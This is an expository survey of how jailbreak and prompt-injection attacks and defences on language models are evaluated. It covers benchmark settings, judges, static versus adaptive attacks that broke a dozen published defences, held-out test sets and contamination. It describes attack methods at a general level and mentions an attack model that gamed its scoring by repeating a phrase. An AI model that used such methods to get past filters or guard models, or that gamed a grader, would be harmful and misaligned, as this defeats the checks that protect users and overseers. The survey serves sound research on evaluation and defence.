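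Other settings are even easier to miss. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several implementations that a careful researcher might choose, varying the conversation template, the filter that removes impossible inputs and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. On Llama 2 7B, GCG reached 91% after 250 steps when the attackers allowed for an invisible space that the model puts before every reply, and 63% when they forgot it. A team that makes this mistake when running an older attack will overestimate how much better its own attack is.

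### Raising a score without improving the method

Optimisation pressure can also act through these choices. Three judges, three response lengths, two temperatures and four limits on attempts produce 72 possible ASRs for one attack on one model. Researchers who look at several and report the most favourable have selected on the score, even though the attack hasn't changed. A team whose attack does badly will probably look for a fault in the setup, and may stop looking once the result improves. Defenders can lower the ASR in the same way, by allowing one attempt, turning the temperature down and using a strict judge.

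Maple and colleagues measured how much an attack's settings can change its attack success rate (ASR). They studied bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 combinations of two settings, the best combination had an ASR of 81% against Mistral 7B, and the average was 16%. If somebody presented the best combination as a new method and used an average one as the baseline, they would report a 65-point improvement even though both were the same attack.

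Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best rate, the average and the share of requests that at least one combination breaks. The average is limited because it depends on which combinations the researchers include, and a real attacker would use a good one. But a wide gap between the best rate and the average is a reason to ask how the baselines were tuned. *Claudini* reports that tuning alone reduced one older attack's training loss from 3.78 to 1.70, and urges anyone who proposes a new attack to tune its competitors just as hard.

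Researchers can also choose the judge's instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that, in a general classification task, more detailed instructions lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could lower it by up to 56.1. Accuracy rarely changed, so checking a judge's accuracy might not reveal that someone had picked a lenient one.

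### How this differs from random error

Random error comes from which requests are on the list and which words the model happens to choose. Before anyone selects results by their score, this error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and it shrinks as testers add requests or repeat the test. A favourable choice of settings always moves the score in the same direction. Testing ten times as many requests would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place, and another team that copied the settings would reproduce it.

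Random error is often large in this field. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%, and many papers use fewer requests. At rates near 50%, two attacks tested on separate sets of 150 requests would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeated attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Most rates varied by up to 20 points between seeds, though each rate was based on only ten requests, so a single request changed it by 10 points. They also collected ten verdicts on each response from a judge whose output was partly random, and counted the attack as successful only if all ten were "harmful". This reduced PAIR's ASR from 96% to 80%, and they regard the higher figure as inflated.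 But the rule changes the definition of success as well as dealing with noise. A borderline response that the judge flags half the time would count as a success half the time with one verdict, but almost never if all ten must agree. Averaging the ten verdicts would have reduced the noise without changing the definition.

One case in Beyer and colleagues' paper involves both kinds of error. They re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the attacks and Claude about 79%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, which chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The significance test had allowed for luck but not for a judge that was harder on Claude. (The original paper also had larger internal tests,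 and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall conclusion.)

Their advice covers both problems. To reduce random error, researchers should test on full lists of requests and report the uncertainty. To limit the effect of their choices, they should:

- document the templates, numerical precision and handling of tokens
- compare attacks at the same cost or the same success rate
- keep single-attempt results apart from many-attempt ones, and allow for the judge's false positives in the latter
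- use several judges, and check around 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence
- report how often a defence refuses harmless requests

Standard pipelines can settle some of these choices before anyone has a result to protect.

Beyer and colleagues also consider the case for small tests. Attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, so requiring long lists of requests would shut out researchers with little computing power. Fifty requests are also enough to detect a very large effect, such as the jump in success rate from 8% to 90% against R2D2.

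## Defences tested on fixed lists of attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. A low attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the defence works, because it may have learned to recognise those attacks and little else, and real attackers change an attack that fails.

How weak the evidence is depends on how easily a bad defence can pass. Call a defence robust if no attack allowed by its threat model gets through. Let π be the share of defences that are robust, and q the chance that a defence which isn't robust passes the test anyway. A robust defence always passes, so the probability that a defence is robust, given that it passed, is:

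π / [π + (1 − π) × q]

Suppose half of all defences are robust. If 80% of the others would pass a static test, a pass raises the probability that a defence is robust only from 50% to 56%. If just 10% of the others would pass a harder test, passing that one raises the probability to 91%. A failure is much more informative. Unless the judge made a mistake, one successful attack proves that the defence isn't robust, however old the attack and however many non-robust defences pass the test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

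### The record with image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples, pictures altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attackers with white-box access usually find the alteration by computing the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and then changing the picture in many small steps in that direction.

The team examined nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the errors it would have led them to. Some put the picture through a step that has no proper gradient, and others altered it at random. Ordinary attacks then failed, so the defences looked strong. The team designed new attacks that broke six of the seven completely and one partly. If a cleaning step barely changes the picture, for instance,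 the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the step weren't there. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the stronger one, which generated fresh attacks throughout training, still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

Almost no researchers tested image defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although most of the developers had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

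The team picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every image defence would fail. They also counted an attack as successful if it pushed accuracy well below the developers' figure, even if it didn't reach zero. Their conclusion was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single attack would have worked on all 13. (Other researchers soon packaged several strong attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack, all the same.)

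### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten all this. Most of them tested new defences on old lists of jailbreaks, or ran general attacks such as GCG without adapting them. The team therefore attacked 12 recent defences, which fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
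- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that look for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before.

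Every attacker proposed an attack, scored it, kept what looked promising and tried again. The team used the gradient attack, a version of GCG, only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model with no safety training got five tries per session, saw the response and score after each, and learned from 32 sessions on every sample. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

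Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated email, calendars and other tools while reading text that may contain an injection. The table compares results under AgentDojo's standard fixed injection and under the search attack. The figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which is for Meta-SecAlign because it is itself a model.

| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
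|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% as first reported, 5% when re-tested | 96% | 37 | 73% |

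The other four defences did no better. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tried. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but the new attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

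These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's original test procedure where it could, so the benchmarks differ, and it chose whichever attack it expected to work best. Even within the table, comparisons are imprecise because each attack rate comes from about 80 scenarios. PIGuard's 71%, for example, has a standard error of five percentage points.

With Gemini, the static attack was not very misleading for most of the prompting and filtering defences, since it already got through 15% to 28% of the time. It was far more misleading with GPT-5 Mini, where it succeeded 0% of the time under every defence tested and with no defence at all. The search attack broke the undefended model 75% of the time, and between 47% and 81% of the time with a defence added. In that test q was effectively 1, because even the undefended model passed. Ma, Li and colleagues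 (2026) ran into the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *AutoDojo*. The static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defence, so all ten defences they added could look nearly perfect.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because some of their own attacks exploited the scoring. In the StruQ test, the attacker model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but did not test the defence.

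Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker but isn't always necessary. The search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time without being told about the defence. When given a full description, it soon found injections that had no effect during MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, people succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Usually several hundred people could try each one, while the search got a single run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The 100% therefore reflects what a crowd can do more than what a typical expert can do. Even so, a developer who had relied on the search alone would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

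### Other tests with new attacks

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found much the same with a single model in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. This version resisted known injections much better than the previous one. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed attacks specifically for the new model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. On office tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the best old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%.

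The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the red-teamers hadn't used. An attacker could therefore prepare an injection without knowing exactly what the victim's agent would be doing.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five malicious goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. These averages combine goals that differ in difficulty and vary widely in harm, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

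Later results show the same pattern, though the gaps vary. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues broke eight prompt-injection defences in 2025, with success rates above 50%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues averaged the highest success rate against each of several defences on a small Qwen model, and got 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many, so the team ran them on 40 cases it had selected as vulnerable.

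*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used software designed to improve prompts to look for dangerous answers instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average danger score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B, and from 0.046 to 0.347 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These increases probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the program rewrote the system prompt, which chatbot users normally can't do, and optimised the score of the same judge that measured the final result. The team checked only 25 of the judge's scores by hand.

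### How strong the attacker should be

A developer might object that most systems will never face an attacker like this. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and in the filter tests they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which someone hiding an injection in a web page would not see.

The objection has some force, because the attacker's resources change the result. PIGuard stopped every static injection when Nasr and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and when Ma and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues' search got through 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues used a weaker attacker, which had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only how many times the injection had worked. It got through 28% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks also differ, so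 the attacker doesn't explain all of the difference, but an "adaptive" success rate should be reported with a description of the attacker.

Still, many of the attacks that worked needed few queries. The medians in the table run from 13 to 46, which anyone with an account could send in an afternoon. An attacker who gets only one chance with the victim can often practise on a copy of the system first. A static list represents an attacker who never adapts, which is an unusual threat model. A developer who wants to claim protection against weak attackers should therefore state what limits those attackers face, and test with an adaptive attack that stays within them.

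### When a broken defence is still worth having

Defences that fail against a determined attacker may still make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 13 to 46. That understates the effect, because the median leaves out the 29% of scenarios where the search never succeeded. In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1% of the injections people submitted against a Gemini model worked without a defence, and 0.4% worked with MELON. For GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, though, the rate was about 2% with or without MELON.

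Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and belong in a broader defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that defences that work through the text the model reads are useful as one layer but guarantee nothing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that costs vary more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

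But a developer who makes this argument has changed the claim from "attacks fail" to "attacks take more effort", and needs different evidence for it. A 0% attack success rate on a fixed list doesn't show how much more effort an attacker would need. The defence can also make the agent less useful. With PIGuard, the agent completed 39% of its users' tasks instead of 74%, a large loss for a defence that made attackers use only 33 more queries.

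Adaptive attacks don't break every defence. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection would necessarily fail in most of their scenarios. Their 12 out of 12 is therefore not an estimate for all defences. Ma and colleagues included four defences that restrict what an agent may do, whatever instructions the text contains. These resisted attacks much better than the filters did. One of them, Progent, limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from, was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the agent's ordinary usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

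*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended setups against an attacker model that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check the model's output, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is better suited to protecting secrets than to stopping most jailbreaks.

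A low success rate for adaptive attacks deserves more trust when the defence limits the agent's permissions, because rewording an injection doesn't help if the agent has no permission to carry it out. Many filters and trained defences depend instead on what an injection looks like, which attackers control.

### What a fixed list can still show

Static tests remain useful for finding failures. In May 2026, FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, first asked the model directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every request. They then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, which worked unchanged on every request. Two attacks they developed themselves, the harder of which took about two and a half hours, succeeded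 99.6% of the time.

Both the direct requests and the old jailbreak were static tests. Refusing the direct requests did not predict how the model would respond to the jailbreak, but failing the jailbreak was enough to show that it was vulnerable. DeepSeek could have run the old jailbreak before release at almost no cost. Struppek and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can patch their copies.

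A static list can also include successful attacks that an adaptive search misses. In a few of Ma and colleagues' tests, the old injection succeeded more often than the new ones, mostly against weak defences. They had required every new injection to differ from the ones the search began with, so the search couldn't keep an old injection that worked. Testers who run both kinds of attack should therefore report the higher success rate as well as the adaptive one.

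How well a fixed list tests a defence depends partly on which models its attacks were collected from. In a public competition with 13 models, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A list of attacks on weak or old models is therefore an easy test for a strong new one. Fewer bad defences would pass a list collected from strong models, at least until developers started training on it.

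### Adaptive attacks as a target

If everyone adopts the same adaptive attacks, developers can tune their defences to those as well. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target. He and colleagues demonstrated the risk by using an automated attacker, RL-Hammer, to generate new injections against a Qwen model and adding them to the model's training. RL-Hammer's injections had converged on two templates, and the model mostly learned to resist those. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different adaptive attack, a genetic search, still succeeded 40% of the time.

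The training did help somewhat. The average success rate of the unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the genetic search had succeeded 57.5% of the time before training. But the model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% instead of 61.9%. Testing only on RL-Hammer's injections would have shown the benefit at its largest and missed most of the remaining weakness.

He and colleagues then built their own defence, RETA, which trains on a deliberately varied set of attacks and has the agent reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, which is much better evidence than a static score. But general attack methods are already becoming standard. The genetic search in the team's early experiments used the default settings from Nasr and colleagues' evaluation, published only eight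 months earlier. This kind of attack adjusts to each defence by trial and error, so developers can't memorise it as they could a fixed list. They can still try several designs and keep the one that best resists this particular search. An attacker who had studied RETA's reasoning step might also find a successful attack that the six general methods missed.

An adaptive test can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another prompt-injection defence, describes an attempt to use a published adaptive attack called PISmith. For most combinations of model and defence, no attempt earned any reward, so the attack had nothing to learn from and never improved. *RAISED* claims protection only against static attacks and warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", although the result could have been reported as near-perfect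 robustness.

One way to check an attack is to run it on a system known to be weak. If it fails there too, withstanding it is very little evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues also advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they often know best where it is weak, and to make it easy for others to try. Tramèr and colleagues objected that papers usually present only the final version of an attack that worked, which encourages readers to copy it. They therefore described each of their 13 attacks from their first reading of the defence onwards, including their initial guesses.

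## Fixed and held-out test sets

Developers can tune an attack or a defence to any test they can see, so an obvious remedy is to keep some test material away from them. The terms "fixed", "held out" and "private" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably for such material. A test set is fixed if everybody gets the same items, held out if developers have not used it for tuning, and private if the testing organisation has not published it.

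| Property | What it protects against | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One model getting easier items than another | Developers learning the items |
| Held out | Scores that depend on quirks of particular items | Flaws that new items share, such as a judge that misreads one style of answer |
| Private | Items ending up in training data, by accident or on purpose | Slow leaks through repeated scores, and mistakes that outsiders would have spotted |

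A test set can have one of these properties without the others. HarmBench's test behaviours are fixed and public, and they stay held out only while researchers follow the rule against tuning on them. If a company checks every new version of its model against a secret list of attacks and keeps the version that does best, the list is still private but no longer held out.

### HarmBench's split

Mazeika and colleagues divided HarmBench's 510 behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Researchers can use the validation behaviours to choose settings and compare versions. They may not tune an attack or a defence on the test behaviours, or on any that are "semantically identical" to them. Without that last condition, a developer could train a model on reworded versions of all 410 and truthfully say that it had not been trained on the test behaviours.

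The rule relies on trust, because anyone can download both lists. It also leaves researchers to decide what counts as identical. A phishing email to a bank's customers and one to members of a pension fund are technically different behaviours, but a model that learns to refuse one will probably refuse the other.

Later models may also train on a published test. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) turned HarmBench's harmful instructions into 830 to 1,330 training examples and also used HarmBench to choose among the resulting models. It reported attack success rates on two other sets, which is good practice, but anyone who later ran HarmBench on one of those models would probably get a result that overstates its resistance to attack.

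Researchers also see their test scores before they decide what to publish, so they can leave out the worse ones. Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model there and published the one that scored highest.

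### Do models do better on tests they have seen?

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them. Its effect on tests of ability is well documented. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a small Qwen model. A version trained on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of the six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. On two of the benchmarks, the contaminated version scored higher than a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

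*CleanScore* (2026) estimates how much better models do on a benchmark's public wording than on reworded questions. The data included 74 versions of Llama 2 7B whose developers deliberately leaked known amounts of test material into the training data. This estimated inflation was 0.187 when the test set had leaked, and close to zero (−0.012) for models trained only on the benchmark's training questions.

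These results may not carry over to safety tests. Each question on a maths benchmark has its own answer, which a model can memorise. On a safety test, the right response to nearly every item is to refuse, so training on the items may teach a model to refuse similar requests too. The score and the model's real safety would then both rise, though probably not equally. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that a model trained on the benchmark's prompts can learn to handle them well without its general safety improving as much.

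There is little direct evidence about safety prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested ten guard models, filters that classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest gap among the ten models was 6.5 points.

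Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore do much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful requests in both. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone:

| Guard model | All public | All new | Harmful public (estimate) | Harmful new (estimate) |
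|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The gap practically disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian, but it remains very large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

Contamination or a difference in difficulty could explain the remaining gap. Many of the new prompts hid the request in a business or research setting, so they were not equivalent to the public ones. Difficulty also varied greatly within the public material. Taken together, the ten filters were wrong on 9% to 28% of prompts in the JailbreakBench categories, but on about 55% of those in two public collections of jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts are also debatable, such as one asking how a supplier gets access to a company's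 database, which a filter might reasonably allow. Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination, and gives a margin of error of about eight points for the new prompts.

A better experiment would have the same people write one large pool of prompts, split it at random, publish one half and later compare new models on both halves. Rewording an old test takes less effort but may not work. *CleanScore* cites a comparison of 20 ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the meaning of the questions made the benchmark reliably more resistant to contamination.

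A developer also cannot easily prove that a model's training data is free of test material. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that "no contamination detected" means only that one method found none with the access it had. A search for exact copies, for example, would miss paraphrases and online discussions of the test.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, already has a pool of this kind. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Three main suppliers wrote new prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses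 it for the published grade. MLCommons often calls the practice set public, but has openly published only 10% of it and supplies the rest on request.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can a company publish the result as an AILuminate result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
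| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

The private judge is a group of models whose identity and training data MLCommons keeps secret. Otherwise, a developer could use the same judge to filter out a chatbot's answers that would lose marks. After an official test, the developer receives the grades but no list of the prompts the chatbot failed.

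Because the two sets come from one pool, a chatbot should score about the same on both. If it does clearly better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably tuned it to them. The check is sensitive because the sets are large. If about 20% of responses are harmful, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than one percentage point between two sets of 12,000. With HarmBench's 100 validation and 410 test behaviours, that margin rises to about nine points, so moderate overfitting could go unnoticed.

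The check can miss overfitting because the two sets share suppliers, categories and style. A developer who trains a chatbot to recognise that style will improve both scores without creating a gap between them. MLCommons tries to prevent this with rules discouraging techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as teaching a chatbot to refuse whole topics because they appear in the benchmark. It can permanently ban a system that breaks the rules. It also holds prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official set to look for overfitting.

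### Keeping prompts from the company under test

Private prompts stop being entirely private when testers use them on a commercial chatbot, because the prompts normally go to its owner's servers, where the owner could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways their benchmark could fail. A contract can forbid recording, but testers still have to trust the company to honour it and to prevent accidents. Testers can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

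In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of another solution, which it calls double-blind evaluation. The trial used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that whoever operates the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it matches what they agreed to.
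2. The company sends in its model, and the testers send in their prompts, both encrypted.
3. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the model on the prompts.
4. The testers receive the results, and the enclave shuts down.

Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's outputs on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation required, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

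*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the testers' prompts. The technical paper is more cautious, since Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI could not inspect all of the model's code because some of it was proprietary, and accepted the arrangement knowing this. The paper gives no safety scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but not whether keeping prompts secret changes a model's results.

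### The Ladder: telling participants less

Even a perfectly secret test gives something away each time it returns a score, which is why the error from reusing it can grow as fast as √(k/n) for k attempts on n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to run a leaderboard that reveals much less. For a test where higher scores are better, it works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, η.
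2. A participant makes a submission, and the organiser scores it on the hidden test. The first score goes on the leaderboard, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. If a later score beats the participant's best reported score by more than η, the organiser reports it, rounded in the same way, and it becomes the new best.
4. If it does not, the organiser repeats the old best score.

Suppose a team submits six versions of an attack, and the margin is two percentage points:

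| Version | ASR on the hidden test | ASR it has to beat | ASR reported to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | None | 42% |
| 2 | 43.1% | 44% | 42% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 44.9% | 48% | 46% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 48% | 46% |
| 6 | 48.9% | 48% | 48% |

The team learns that versions 2, 4 and 5 were not clear improvements, but not whether they were slightly better or much worse. This defeats the trick of submitting random answers and combining those that happen to score higher, because it relies on seeing small differences in score. With a two-point margin, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many versions the team submits.

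Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best reported score is at most of the order of:

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On a test with 410 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 16%, while √(k/n) grows tenfold. But the guarantee is weak on such a small test. Ignoring constants, the limit for 1,000 submissions is about 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. The margin is s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. If two attacks are about equally good but get different results on 20% of behaviours, s is about 0.45. The new attack would have to beat the previous best by 2.2 points on a test of 410 behaviours, and by 6.3 points on a test of 50.

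They tried this version against a deliberate attempt to exploit a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores that were far too good, while the Ladder's were only slightly off. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had, so withholding small improvements did little harm. But there had been little overfitting in that competition, so the test could not show much benefit either.

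Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Held-out test sets are also harder to run for red teaming. Kaggle can give participants the test questions and hide only the answers, but an attacker needs to know the behaviour to write a test case for it. To keep the behaviours hidden, the organiser would have to collect attack programs and run them itself. GCG once took 20 minutes per test case, and at that speed one test case for each of 300 behaviours would take 100 hours of GPU time per submission.

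The Ladder also does not separate real improvements from attacks that fool the judge, because both can beat the old score by a wide margin. Researchers can use the idea without an organiser. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks the test only to see whether a new version is clearly better than the last is already doing much the same thing, and they suggest this as one reason why reused tests sometimes cause so little trouble.

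### How a fixed set ages

A fixed test gradually becomes less informative. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) sent HarmBench requests without jailbreaks to ten newer or more varied models. On average, 18.4% succeeded, compared with up to 81.8% for a new set of prompts built from recent attacks. These two figures do not measure ageing alone, because plain requests are easier to refuse than jailbreaks, and good safety training should also produce a low success rate.

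The old requests could still distinguish between models. For 76% of model pairs, the confidence intervals of their success rates did not overlap, compared with 71% for the new set with the highest success rate. Distinguishing between models becomes difficult when nearly all of them score close to zero. Four successes on 410 behaviours are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so one model could be several times safer than another without the test showing it.

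Harms also change. The first version of AILuminate covered only single exchanges with a chatbot, so a good grade on it does not show whether an agent that reads email is safe. MLCommons plans to replace prompts over time and requires companies to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. But each replacement makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless somebody runs the same models on both versions.

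### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping a test secret protects it from its users' mistakes, but also makes its designers' mistakes harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the list of requests used in one jailbreak study, which let them show that many were barely harmful. Nobody outside MLCommons can check AILuminate's official prompts or its judge in this way. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few harmful responses as possible, and they say it wrongly flags many harmless ones as a result. A developer with a poor grade cannot look at the failed prompts to see whether the judge was right.

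Publishing a random sample of a held-out test set lets outsiders estimate how many of its prompts are unsuitable, but does not help them check the judge. For example, outsiders can read the 1,200 open prompts from AILuminate's practice set, which came from the same pool as the official ones. If they found that 5% were unsuitable, the figure for the whole pool would probably be between about 4% and 6%.

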